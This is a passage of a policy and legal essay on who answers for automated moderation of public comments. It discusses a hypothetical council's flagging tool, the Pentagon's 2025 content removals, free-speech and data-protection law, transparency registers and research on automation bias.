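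One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off the emergency pumps, but no gauge showed them directly how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank. They had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer for those accidents. They became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to take the blame when a story breaks quickly.

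If a deleted comment caused a local scandal, the officer's name would be the first a reporter found. A council could therefore keep a human in the loop mainly to have someone to blame, which is why Elish's analysis seriously challenges any claim that responsibility "stays with staff".

The best way to protect staff from unfair blame is to hold each person responsible only for what they controlled. If the manager allowed five hours a year for the 875 flagged comments, the officer would have about 20 seconds for each, and the manager would bear more responsibility than the officer. This works only if outsiders can find out who set the hours. If an agency records which officer made each removal but not who set the threshold, it makes the officer a crumple zone who absorbs the blame for other people's decisions, even if it didn't intend to.

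### An agency with no reviewer

If reviewers so easily become scapegoats, perhaps an agency should do without them and take responsibility for the automated decisions itself. NHS.UK came close to this when its tool rejected most of the unsuitable patient reviews without anyone reading them. An agency is a legal person that can publish its rules, hear complaints, pay compensation and replace the tool. Bovens notes that courts and auditors often prefer to deal with the organisation because they then do not have to work out which official did what.

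Much of this is right. The five-step argument is about who must answer for a removal, and an agency can answer for removing a comment that none of its staff read beforehand. Whether the law allows this is a separate question. But an agency with no reviewer still needs people. A resident who is told only "Your comment scored 0.81" doesn't learn which rule she broke or how. If she asks, someone has to read the comment, find a reason or admit there is none, and have the authority to restore it.

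The people who chose automation must also share the agency's responsibility. Thompson does not object to holding organisations responsible, as long as individuals are held responsible too. If Marlford let the tool remove everything above the threshold, the officer's share of responsibility for wrongful removals would pass to the more senior official who approved that policy.

### Who answers for what

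These replies suggest a way to divide the work. Each person or body answers for what it could know and could change.

| | Could know | Could change | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The comment, its context and the rule | Whether this comment stays up | Reading it, applying the rule and recording a reason |
| Manager | How many flags are wrong, how many appeals succeed, how long review takes | The threshold and the reviewer's workload | The balance between false flags and misses, and whether the reviewer has time to disagree with the tool |
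| Senior official | Test results, complaints and alternatives | Whether and where the agency uses the tool | Approving it, setting clear rules, and making sure staff can reverse mistakes |
| Supplier | How it trained and tested the tool, and what it has altered since | The model, its default settings and its documentation | Telling the agency the truth about errors, and fixing faults |

For the bus comment, the officer is responsible for reading "parasites" as abuse of the four authors. That reading was defensible, and being responsible for it means explaining it, not being punished. The manager is responsible for the threshold that put the comment in the queue. The officer is not responsible for missed comments, because they never reach the queue.

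"Could know" is deliberately wider than "did know", so that a manager cannot shed responsibility by collecting no figures. It also creates a duty to pass information on, which matters most for the supplier. Matthias's point about instructions applies here, because a supplier gives the council some control over the tool's errors on ordinary comments if it reports how often they happen, but not if it advertises only "94% accuracy".

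The supplier usually owes its contractual duties to the council, not to residents. A resident with a complaint goes to Marlford, which can pursue the supplier. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues similarly that American agencies need enforceable accountability covering their vendors' use of AI as well as their own.

### The Pentagon's removals

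In early 2025 the US Department of Defense took down many articles and photographs about women and minorities in the armed forces. The episode is a hard test of the division above because several layers of officials took part and a spokesman partly blamed AI.

The Department of Defense's *Digital Content Refresh* (2025), issued on 26 February, gave the department's components, such as the armed services, until 5 March to remove news articles, photos and videos that "promote Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion (DEI)". An official wrote it as the approval authority for public affairs, and press reports attribute the order to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Components that missed the deadline had to hide everything they had published during the Biden administration until they had reviewed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon DEI removal efforts marred by 'incorrectly' flagged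 content*.

*Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025), published two days after the deadline, described a database of more than 26,000 flagged images. Many had already been removed, but others were still visible. The flagged images included some of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, apparently because of its name. Others showed a dredging project whose engineer was named Gay, and biologists who had recorded the gender of fish.

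#### AI, keyword search and human choice

The evidence that AI caused these errors is thin. On 20 March the chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that some important content had come down incorrectly "because of the realities of AI tools and other software", but he did not name the tools. In MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge*, an Associated Press report, officials spoke of AI "computer commands" that searched websites for dozens of words. The program added "DEI" to the web address of any item containing one of them, which led to its removal. Ordinary software could do all of that, and it is unclear whether the department used any trained classifier or language model.

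Keyword search is much better documented. Defence officials told Bertrand, Britzky and Liebermann (*Military was instructed to search keywords including 'first' and 'history'*) that the order was so vague that units were told to read it "broadly" and search for such words. In ABC News' *DOD says it 'mistakenly removed' Jackie Robinson, other content from website*, an official blamed the search terms for the removal of a page about Robinson, the baseball player and army veteran. The mistakes fit this explanation, since a word search cannot distinguish a surname from a topic.

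People chose the search terms, however, and decided what to do with the results. Officials told the Associated Press that staff often did not know what the limits were and erred on the side of removal, because leaving up a stray post could get a senior officer fired. On social media, where the automated search worked less well, troops and civilians went through years of posts by hand, so software cannot have caused the mistakes they made there. An official quoted by the American Homefront Project (2025) speculated that some people might be removing too much on purpose to discredit the order, and Parnell also mentioned content that had been "maliciously removed".

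#### Who could have known and changed what

The staff who handled the images could have recognised the Enola Gay, and some of them share responsibility for not speaking up. But they had little opportunity to do so. The Marine Corps had one civilian available for the work and estimated that this person identified at least 10,000 images. Over seven eight-hour days, that is about 20 seconds an image.

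Commanders and agency heads chose the search terms or passed them on, and they could have had someone check a sample of the results before any content came down. An official summary, the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Releases Digital Content Refresh Memorandum* (2025), made components responsible for compliance but did not give them control over the deadline. More than two weeks after that deadline, officials were still waiting for guidance on whether a military "first", such as the first female fighter pilot, counted as history they could restore.

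Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the leaders who issued the order and kept it in force. They set a one-week deadline for a department with more than 1,000 public websites, left the definition of forbidden content open-ended, and threatened to hide four years of material if staff were slow. They could have foreseen that people working this way would remove things by mistake, even without predicting the Enola Gay case in particular. Nobody can say what a supplier should answer for until the department says which tools it used.

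Elish's theory would predict that the nearest workers would take the blame in a story that broke this fast. Parnell instead put the blame mainly on software, which cannot answer questions. Porter and colleagues also describe institutions avoiding responsibility by shifting it onto a machine. The software may well have been one of the causes, but someone decided to act on its output without checking it. The press secretary, John Ullyot, lost that role after the uproar over the Robinson page, according to a Washington Post report cited by the Washington Examiner. Losing the role is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but it does not settle who should answer for the deadline or the search terms.

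The department did correct some mistakes. It restored pages about Robinson, the Navajo Code Talkers and the Japanese American 442nd regiment. Lopez reported in *Defense Department Reassesses Archived Content*, an article by the department's own news service, that staff were reviewing archived content for more mistakes. But the restorations often followed public complaints, which favoured famous people and well-organised groups. The leaders had also left each unit to preserve what it took down, and workers often kept only screenshots. By 22 March, officials expected that most of the deleted images would never return.

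## What the law requires of the agency

Most of what the Pentagon took down in 2025 was its own material, and US free-speech law gives outsiders almost no right to make a government keep its own articles and photographs online. The comment about the 14 bus is different because a resident wrote it. A public body must therefore know whose speech it is removing to tell whether the removal needs a legal justification.

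Some of these rules are more binding than others. Courts enforce constitutions, statutes and the rulings of higher courts. Governments issue directives that their own departments must follow, although a resident usually cannot sue over a breach. Guidance is only advice, but a council that ignores it may have to explain why.

### The public's speech and the government's own

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what government bodies may do to other people's speech, and the limits are stricter in some places than in others. Judge Garcia (2024) sets out the categories in *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak*, a federal appeals ruling on an agency's comment pages. Parks and pavements are traditional public forums, and a government creates a designated public forum when it deliberately opens another place to general expression. In either, the government cannot exclude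 a viewpoint, and it can restrict content only if the restriction passes strict scrutiny, the hardest test in US constitutional law. A government creates a limited public forum when it opens a place only for certain subjects. It may then exclude other subjects, as long as its rules are reasonable for the forum's purpose and neutral between viewpoints. These limits don't apply when the government speaks for itself, because it may choose its own message.

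If Marlford were in the United States, its page would probably be a limited public forum, since it invites comments on one bus route and publishes its rules. The officer could remove a complaint about parking, but could not remove a comment for opposing the cut. The rule against abuse would be harder to defend. The Congressional Research Service's *Lindke v. Freed and Government Officials' Use of Social Media* (2024) notes that courts have found violations where officials barred speech because it offended them, so removing the "parasites" comment might well be a violation.

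A public body that publishes no rules for comments has even less freedom to remove them. In September 2022, when Kenneth Leners chaired the governing board of Cedar Lake, a town in Wisconsin, the town's website carried a post supporting stricter regulation of recreational vehicles. Elizabeth Schulte, who co-owns property in the town, criticised the post in the comments. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *First Amendment-Fourteenth Amendment-Viewpoint Discrimination in a Public Forum* (2026), Leners removed the critics' comments, barred them from making more and eventually deleted every comment on the post. After threats of legal action, the board closed the site's comment sections.

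In *Elizabeth Schulte v. Kenneth Leners*, an appeals court opinion by Easterbrook (2026) treated the town's comment section as a forum for private speech because the town had set no limits on what people could write. The court also refused Leners qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. At this early stage, no court has decided whether Schulte's account is true, but an American official who deletes critics' comments can evidently be sued personally.

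The First Amendment does not bind private citizens, so it does not always apply to what officials do on their own social media accounts. James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, posted about both his family and his job on Facebook, deleted unwelcome comments and blocked the people who wrote them. In *Lindke v. Freed*, a unanimous Supreme Court held that an official's posts count as the government's only if the official had actual authority to speak for the government and claimed to be using that authority when posting (Barrett, 2024).

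The authority can come from written law or settled custom, but looking official is not enough. A label such as "personal page" creates a strong presumption that the posts are private, unless a post carries out official business. Blocking someone exposes an official to more risk than deleting one comment, because a court reviewing a deletion looks only at the post under which the comment appeared, while a court reviewing a block must consider every post on which the person wanted to comment. The Congressional Research Service points out that an official who meets both conditions has not necessarily broken the law, because the court must still decide what kind of forum the page was and whether the removal was lawful there.

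The *Lindke* test is not needed for Marlford's consultation page, because the council runs it. But if a councillor turned on an automatic filter on her own page, the test would determine whether the First Amendment covered what the filter hid.

### Two rulings on automatic filters

American judges have ruled on public bodies that let software hide comments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, said it had too few staff to read every comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. It enforced its rule against off-topic posts with lists of words, including "animal", "testing" and "cruel", and the platforms automatically hid any comment containing one of them. Animal rights campaigners sued the NIH.

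Garcia found that NIH had created a limited public forum and could in principle keep discussion on topic, but that the way it did so was unreasonable. One NIH post showed the eye of an anaesthetised zebrafish, and the filter would have hidden the comment "animal testing on zebrafish is cruel", which NIH admitted was on topic. NIH had never defined "off-topic", even for its own moderators.

The court also objected to how the filters worked. They took no account of the post or the rest of the comment, and nobody checked the hidden comments to restore acceptable ones. NIH usually did not tell commenters that it had hidden their comments, gave them little chance of getting them restored, and did not routinely review its word list. The judges contrasted this with an earlier Supreme Court case about libraries whose pornography filters sometimes blocked innocent sites by mistake. Readers in that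 case only had to ask a librarian to unblock the site.

A language model would answer part of this criticism, because it can read a comment alongside the post. It would not define "off-topic", notify the author or provide a way to appeal. Each missing safeguard gave the judges another reason to find the system unreasonable. But the ruling does not make any one of these safeguards a constitutional duty, and a body with a clear rule and a good tool might win without one of them.

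The University of Wisconsin–Madison lost a similar case over both its filters and its staff. According to Pryor (2025), in *Madeline Krasno v. Jennifer Mnookin*, the university reserved the right to remove "any content for any reason" and ran no audits of how staff applied this policy. Krasno, who had once cared for the university's research monkeys, commented on a post about dairy cows that the university should shut its laboratories. The university hid her comment. Under the same post, it left up a comment from another user who hoped to be admitted the following year, though that comment was no more related to dairy cows. It also restricted Krasno's Instagram account, the only account it had restricted when she sued. The court found the university's off-topic rule neither reasonable nor viewpoint-neutral, with Judge Easterbrook dissenting.

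The filters were also easy to evade. Krasno got two later comments past them by putting spaces between letters and swapping a few, so her argument stayed visible in garbled form even though the university had hidden the plain version.

### Library collections

Readers who object when a library removes a book have a much weaker position in parts of the United States. In Llano County, Texas, the public library removed 17 books, including comic stories about farting, a sex education guide and two histories of racism. The county described this as routine weeding. A district court found that the county's real motive was to keep readers from certain views, and ordered the books back onto the shelves.

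In *Little v. Llano County*, the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that order for two reasons (Duncan, 2025). Ten of the 17 judges agreed that readers cannot use a right to receive information to challenge a library's choice of books. Only seven joined the part of the opinion holding that the collection is the government's own speech, by which a library tells the public that it thinks these books are worth reading. Many summaries miss this difference. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, attributes the government-speech holding to a 10–7 majority, although the opinion's note on the votes shows otherwise.

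The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 December 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*. The ruling therefore remained binding in the three states, but the Court did not endorse it for the rest of the country. If a public library in one of those states withdrew a novel because an AI tool had misread it, readers could not invoke their right to receive information to get the book back, however unreliable the tool was. They would have to rely on state law or the library's own policy.

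The Eighth Circuit's *Penguin Random House, LLC v. Robbins* (2026) concerns an Iowa law that requires schools to remove books that describe sex acts. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that a three-judge panel concluded that the government probably has broad, though not unlimited, authority over such books. According to op de Beeck (2026), in *PRH, Iowa Safe Schools Petition Appeals Court*, the panel treated the choice of school library books as school-sponsored speech, and the publishers and a students' group asked the full court to rehear their challenges.

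### Article 10 in Europe

Marlford's position depends on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". In the UK, the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a council to breach this right. American courts begin by classifying the forum, while European courts ask whether the authority interfered with expression and, if so, whether it can justify the interference. To justify it, the authority must show that the restriction was allowed by a sufficiently clear law, served an aim listed in the Article, such as protecting the reputation or rights of others, and was necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes proportionality, so it counts against the authority if a milder measure would have worked just as well.

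Article 10 does not oblige a council to publish everything it receives, but taking something down after publication is harder to defend than declining to publish it. In *Saliyev v. Russia* (2010), a municipally owned newspaper printed an article and then withdrew the copies from sale. The European Court of Human Rights treated the withdrawal as an interference and found a violation. Marlford publishes comments first and checks them afterwards, so each removal resembles that withdrawal. Authors have a weaker claim against a site that screens comments before publication, as NHS.UK did with reviews.

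To defend its handling of the bus comment, Marlford could cite its published rule and the four named authors' reputations. Its case is weakest on proportionality. Courts expect public servants to tolerate more criticism of their work than private individuals must, and the council could have invited the resident to replace one word. Eight days is also a long time in a short consultation.

A children's author also received more protection under the Convention than readers received in Texas. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), a state university suspended distribution of a book of fairy tales, two of which featured same-sex couples, then resumed it with labels warning that the book could harm children under 14. The Court found that this breached the author's rights. It has not accepted a general rule that whatever a public institution distributes is the state's own speech. The comparison with Llano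 is imperfect because that case concerned readers rather than an author.

The Convention does not protect every comment. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the same court upheld a fine on a local politician who had failed to remove other people's hateful comments from his Facebook wall. A public body that responds to free-speech law by removing nothing could therefore also face legal consequences.

English courts also require a council that consults the public to consider the responses conscientiously before it decides, a duty that moderators may overlook. If Marlford wrongly removes a comment from the website and also leaves it out of the papers for the officials deciding on the bus route, the removal could become a ground for challenging their decision. The council can largely avoid this risk by passing removed comments to those officials with any abuse or private details blacked out.

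### Decisions by machine

Data protection law governs how the council reached its decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A contract, a specific law or the person's explicit consent can justify an exception. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A law that creates an exception must contain suitable safeguards.

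Under the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, an organisation cannot always avoid the Article by having a person act on a machine's output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a woman would repay her debts, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

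Under this reasoning, the answer for Marlford would depend on what the officer does with the queue. More than half of the flagged comments should stay up, so an officer who removed nearly all of them would be drawing strongly on the score, even if they signed each removal. An officer who restored about half would clearly be doing more than following the score.

Even so, Article 22 would probably not cover the bus comment, because the effect is too small. Losing a comment for eight days annoys its author and may slightly weaken her influence on the route, whereas a refused loan can change where someone lives. In non-binding guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities look for a substantial or lasting effect on someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, or for exclusion or discrimination. Barring a resident from the whole consultation would come closer to that threshold. In 2024 a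 court in Amsterdam applied Article 22 to the social network X, which had automatically made a user's account harder to find, and the court took his professional use of the account into consideration. A regulator might similarly take a removal seriously if it deprived a trader of many reviews.

Archives and libraries will rarely meet the conditions. If a tool withdraws a pamphlet by a long-dead author, it makes no decision about a living person, and data protection law does not apply to the dead.

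#### The UK's new test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can define meaningful involvement further by regulation.

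An organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automation must tell the person affected, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Most organisations no longer have to qualify for one of the old exceptions before automating such decisions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, including data about health and political opinions. These limits could matter more to public moderation than the general rule, because patient reviews contain a lot of health information and comments on a council's plans often reveal political opinions. But they too apply only to decisions with a significant effect, and an ordinary removal will seldom have one.

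Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion article written while the Act was still a Bill, warned that the legislation would leave people exposed to biased decisions without adequate protection. It also cited a ruling by Amsterdam's Court of Appeal, which found no meaningful human input in Uber's dismissal of drivers because the drivers could not appeal and the employees who handled the cases did not necessarily know enough to change the outcome. The ruling does not bind British courts, but it suggests that an officer at Marlford who does not know the site's rules, or has no power to depart from the recommendation, would do little to make the human involvement meaningful in law.

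### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties on human oversight, but they apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, a supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

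Comment moderation is not on the high-risk list in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that decide who gets public benefits, sort job applications or watch for cheating in exams. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. A tool that removes insults from a page about a referendum has a different purpose, but someone who set it to suppress one side's arguments could hardly claim that it did.

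The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks. Under the Act, older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

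No council has to meet Articles 14 and 26 for an ordinary comment tool, now or after 2027, but the articles are still a useful checklist for a contract. Marlford could use its contract to require the supplier to explain the tool's error rates and keep logs.

### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a host that removes an author's content to tell the author what it has restricted, the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means and how to seek redress. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the responses, so a platform cannot decide complaints by automated means alone.

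It is doubtful that these rules apply to a public body's own site. The Act covers services normally provided for remuneration, whether from users or advertising. A council that funds a consultation page from taxes and sells nothing on it is probably outside the Act. A company that hosts the page for the council may be covered. If so, it must give authors reasons for its own removals, but it may be exempt from the complaint rules if it has fewer than 50 staff.

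On Facebook, both kinds of law can apply to the same thread. Meta must give reasons when it removes a comment under its own terms. When the council hides a comment on its official page, it is exercising public power and must comply with Article 10.

The Act does not apply in the UK. Marlford's notice to the resident still met most of the standard, but it omitted that a tool had picked out her comment.

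### Rules for federal agencies in Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, but not provinces or cities. It applies to systems that assist officials as well as ones that replace them. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people that they use automation, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

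The Directive covers administrative decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Removing a comment from a federal consultation could affect an interest, though less clearly than refusing a permit. If the Directive applied, the tool would probably be at a low impact level, where it could decide alone.

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to block, remove, hide or limit the reach of protected speech. This presumption is more favourable to commenters than the GDPR, because they need not show that losing one comment seriously affected them.

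An agency with such a tool must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, arrange human oversight and offer a way to appeal. These practices would apply if NIH replaced its word lists with a language model. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. The memorandum also gives members of the public no right to sue, so they would have to rely on the First Amendment.

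| Rule | Who must follow it | Who can enforce it | Does it reach a removed comment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | US public bodies at every level | The author, in court | Yes, in a forum for the public's speech |
| Article 10 of the Convention | Public authorities in 46 European countries | The author, in national courts and then in Strasbourg | Yes, at least after publication |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations handling personal data in the EU | The author and the data protection regulator | Only if the tool in effect decides and the effect is significant |
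| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations handling personal data in the UK | The author and the ICO | Only without meaningful human involvement, and if the effect is significant |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI, from December 2027 | National regulators | No |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 17 and 20 | Commercial hosts and platforms in the EU | National regulators and, for the largest platforms, the Commission | Yes, if a commercial service removed it |
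| Canada's Directive | Federal departments | The Treasury Board, internally | Possibly, at a low level |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | The Office of Management and Budget, internally | Yes, if the speech is protected and the tool's output is a principal basis |

### Records, reasons and appeals

A right against wrongful removal does little for a resident who cannot find out what happened. Suppose Marlford's website had deleted the bus comment and kept no record of it. The resident who wrote it could not prove what it said, the council could not show why it had removed the comment, and a judge would have nothing to examine.

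An adequate record would include the comment exactly as she submitted it, the version of the tool, the score of 0.81, the recommendation to remove, the threshold of 0.70 and the name of the manager who set it. It would also show which officer decided, when, under which rule and for what reason. The recommendation and the decision need separate entries, because the word "removed" alone doesn't show whether the officer agreed with the recommendation or never opened the comment. For the appeal, the record would add her argument, the colleague's name and the decision to restore.

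Under data protection law, the resident can already ask Marlford for the personal data it holds about her, which will normally include the comment, its score and any notes on it. Anyone can use freedom of information law to ask for totals, such as how many flagged comments officers removed and how many appeals succeeded, but the law covers only what the council has recorded.

Marlford needs to keep the file long enough to answer a legal challenge, but data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. In England, a claimant must normally apply for judicial review promptly and within three months, and someone relying on the Human Rights Act usually has a year. Marlford could reasonably keep each record for a little over a year, then delete the text and keep the counts.

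English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, although courts often require them where fairness demands it. A council that gives no reasons would still struggle to show that a removal was proportionate. Reasons also have to be specific. The resident won her appeal because the officer's reason was specific enough for her to answer. If the notice had said only that she had breached the community guidelines, she would have had to guess what to argue.

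The appeal worked partly because the colleague had taken no part in the first decision. The Digital Services Act and the GDPR require a human to be involved at some stage, but neither explicitly requires an appeal to go to someone new. That requirement comes from general principles of fairness, which bar people from judging their own decisions where there is a practical alternative. Because Marlford has only one moderating officer, it must train someone from another department or exchange appeals with a neighbouring council. The NHS.UK reviews also showed that an appeal helps only people who know they have something to appeal against.

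If the resident had lost, she could have complained for free to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. The ombudsman's recommendations are not legally binding, but councils almost always follow them. For a dispute over a single comment, this is a far more realistic remedy than a court case.

### Public registers

Records of individual decisions help people who already suspect that something went wrong, while everyone else can learn from a public register that a tool exists. The main British register publishes the records that bodies such as the DWP make under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. Marlford's tool should qualify, because it determines which comments an officer reads.

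A record under the standard should include a plain description of the tool, its supplier and the job title of the senior person accountable for its use. The job title could protect junior staff because it identifies someone above them as accountable before anything goes wrong. A body can leave out details that would help people cheat the system or expose it to attack, and under the guidance a record with gaps is better than no record. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

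Government policy, not statute, requires central government departments to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), while the guidance only encourages councils to do so. The government first published the standard in November 2021 and began making it mandatory for departments in 2024. By May 2025 the register held 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Compliance under the voluntary system was very poor, with only about six records in the standard's first two and a half years. A few months before May 2025, when the register held 47 records, Computer Weekly complained that departments were still disclosing too little.

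The policy clearly made a difference, but nobody outside government can calculate a compliance rate because there is no public count of the tools that should be on the register. By June 2026 the UK government had listed 37 organisations on it, including NHS England and nine of England's more than 300 councils.

Canadian departments publish their impact assessments, and US agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The EU's planned public database of high-risk systems will not include comment moderation, because the EU does not list it as high-risk.

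A register entry does not prove that a tool works, or even that its owner has measured its errors. If Marlford published a record, it could follow the DWP's example and disclose its tool's errors, along with the number of successful appeals. Councillors and residents could then ask why the threshold is 0.70.

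## When a human review is a real decision

Even a complete record shows only that Marlford's officer chose "remove" or "keep". An officer who clicks "remove" on every flag without reading leaves the same entries as one who considers each comment. The council needs to know which kind of review it has, because it matters under UK data protection law whether human involvement is meaningful, and because the council's answer to every resident depends on an officer having actually decided.

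Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people and machines, describe human oversight as a function

ρ(*x*, *y*, *z*) ∈ {accept, reject},

where *x* is the item, *y* is the machine's output and *z* is the reviewer's own expertise. In these terms, a review is a real decision if a different comment, or a better-informed officer, could produce a different answer to the same recommendation. If the officer accepts every flag, *x* and *z* make no difference and the review is only a signature.

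### Five conditions

One of Marlford's 475 false flags is on the comment "Kill the 14 and you kill this estate," which the rules plainly allow. An officer will decide within seconds to keep it if they have the authority to disagree with the tool, enough time, the full comment with its context, knowledge of the rule, and no reason to fear overriding the recommendation. If any one of these is missing, the officer can easily remove the comment.

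Suppose officers can confirm the removal of a flagged comment with one click, but must email the manager and wait for approval to keep it. The officer still reads the comment and may well think the tool is wrong, but has no authority to act on that view.

Time matters more for harder comments. The estate comment needed only a few seconds. The "parasites" comment needed someone to find the plan's cover page and then ask whether the resident had seen it, which could easily take five minutes. An officer with 20 seconds for each flag has time to recognise a figure of speech but not to look anything up. Reviewing Marlford's 875 flags a year would take just under 15 hours at one minute each, and about 73 hours at five minutes each.

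Software can also hide context by the way it displays a comment. If the officer sees a list of flagged sentences without the pages they came from, the officer cannot tell whether "the 14" is a bus, a house or a group of people. Punzi and colleagues give the similar case of a message that a moderator cannot understand on its own because it is about an event that happened elsewhere.

An officer can have all of this and still not know the rule. Marlford's rule forbids abuse of identifiable people. An officer who thinks it forbids violent language will read the estate comment carefully and remove it in good faith, and the tool's label will seem to confirm that reading.

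Penalties can be informal. If the manager forwards every complaint about a comment left up, and hears nothing from residents whose comments were removed, the officer learns that removing comments is safer. *The Bills Igniting Book Bans*, by PEN America, a free-expression organisation that tracks book removals, describes American school laws that create much stronger pressure of this kind. In 2022 Missouri made it a crime for school staff to give students certain sexual images, and schools pulled nearly 300 books in the following months. A state judge struck the law down in November 2025. Georgia gives administrators ten days to decide a challenge to a book. Florida schools must take a book off the shelf within five days if someone alleges that it describes sexual conduct, even if nobody has reviewed it yet.

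Even a partial failure of these conditions does damage. If Marlford's staff approve 30% of the false flags, the council will remove about 142 acceptable comments a year, nearly three a week, each recorded under an officer's name. With the 400 correct removals, that makes 542 in total, more than a quarter of them wrongful.

### How people treat a machine's advice

There is little experimental evidence on moderators at public bodies, so most of the evidence below comes from other tasks. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) is the work closest to government and reports three experiments in the Netherlands. It distinguishes two ways of following advice badly. Automation bias means relying too much on a machine's advice despite warning signs from other sources. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype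 about the person concerned.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to make hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts. Some received a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent prediction from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, those advised by the algorithm were no more likely to follow the prediction than those advised by the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants also showed selective adherence, following advice more often when it agreed with a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

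The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold when officials are less alert to it.

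A council should take only limited comfort from the experiments' failure to find automation bias, because they compared a machine's advice with a person's, and people may accept both too easily. A resident whose comment was falsely flagged is no better off because the officer would have deferred to a colleague just as readily. Selective adherence is also hard to notice from totals. An officer who rejects half of all flags might look independent but still confirm nearly every flag on comments in imperfect English.

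More recent work is less encouraging. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Interviews pointed to failures of knowledge and incentives as much as of attention, because participants needed guidance on when to override the system and some said they put their company's interests before fairness.

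Language models pose a further difficulty because their advice comes with a fluent justification. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with a model's recommendations available. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, even though all of them had taken a course on using AI. The trial was small, and a diagnosis is harder than most moderation decisions, but it suggests that warning staff about AI errors is not enough.

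What the screen shows may matter more. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check factual claims with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. For Marlford, that would mean showing the rule and the plan's cover page next to the comment, and leaving out the word "remove".

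#### Green's objection to oversight policies

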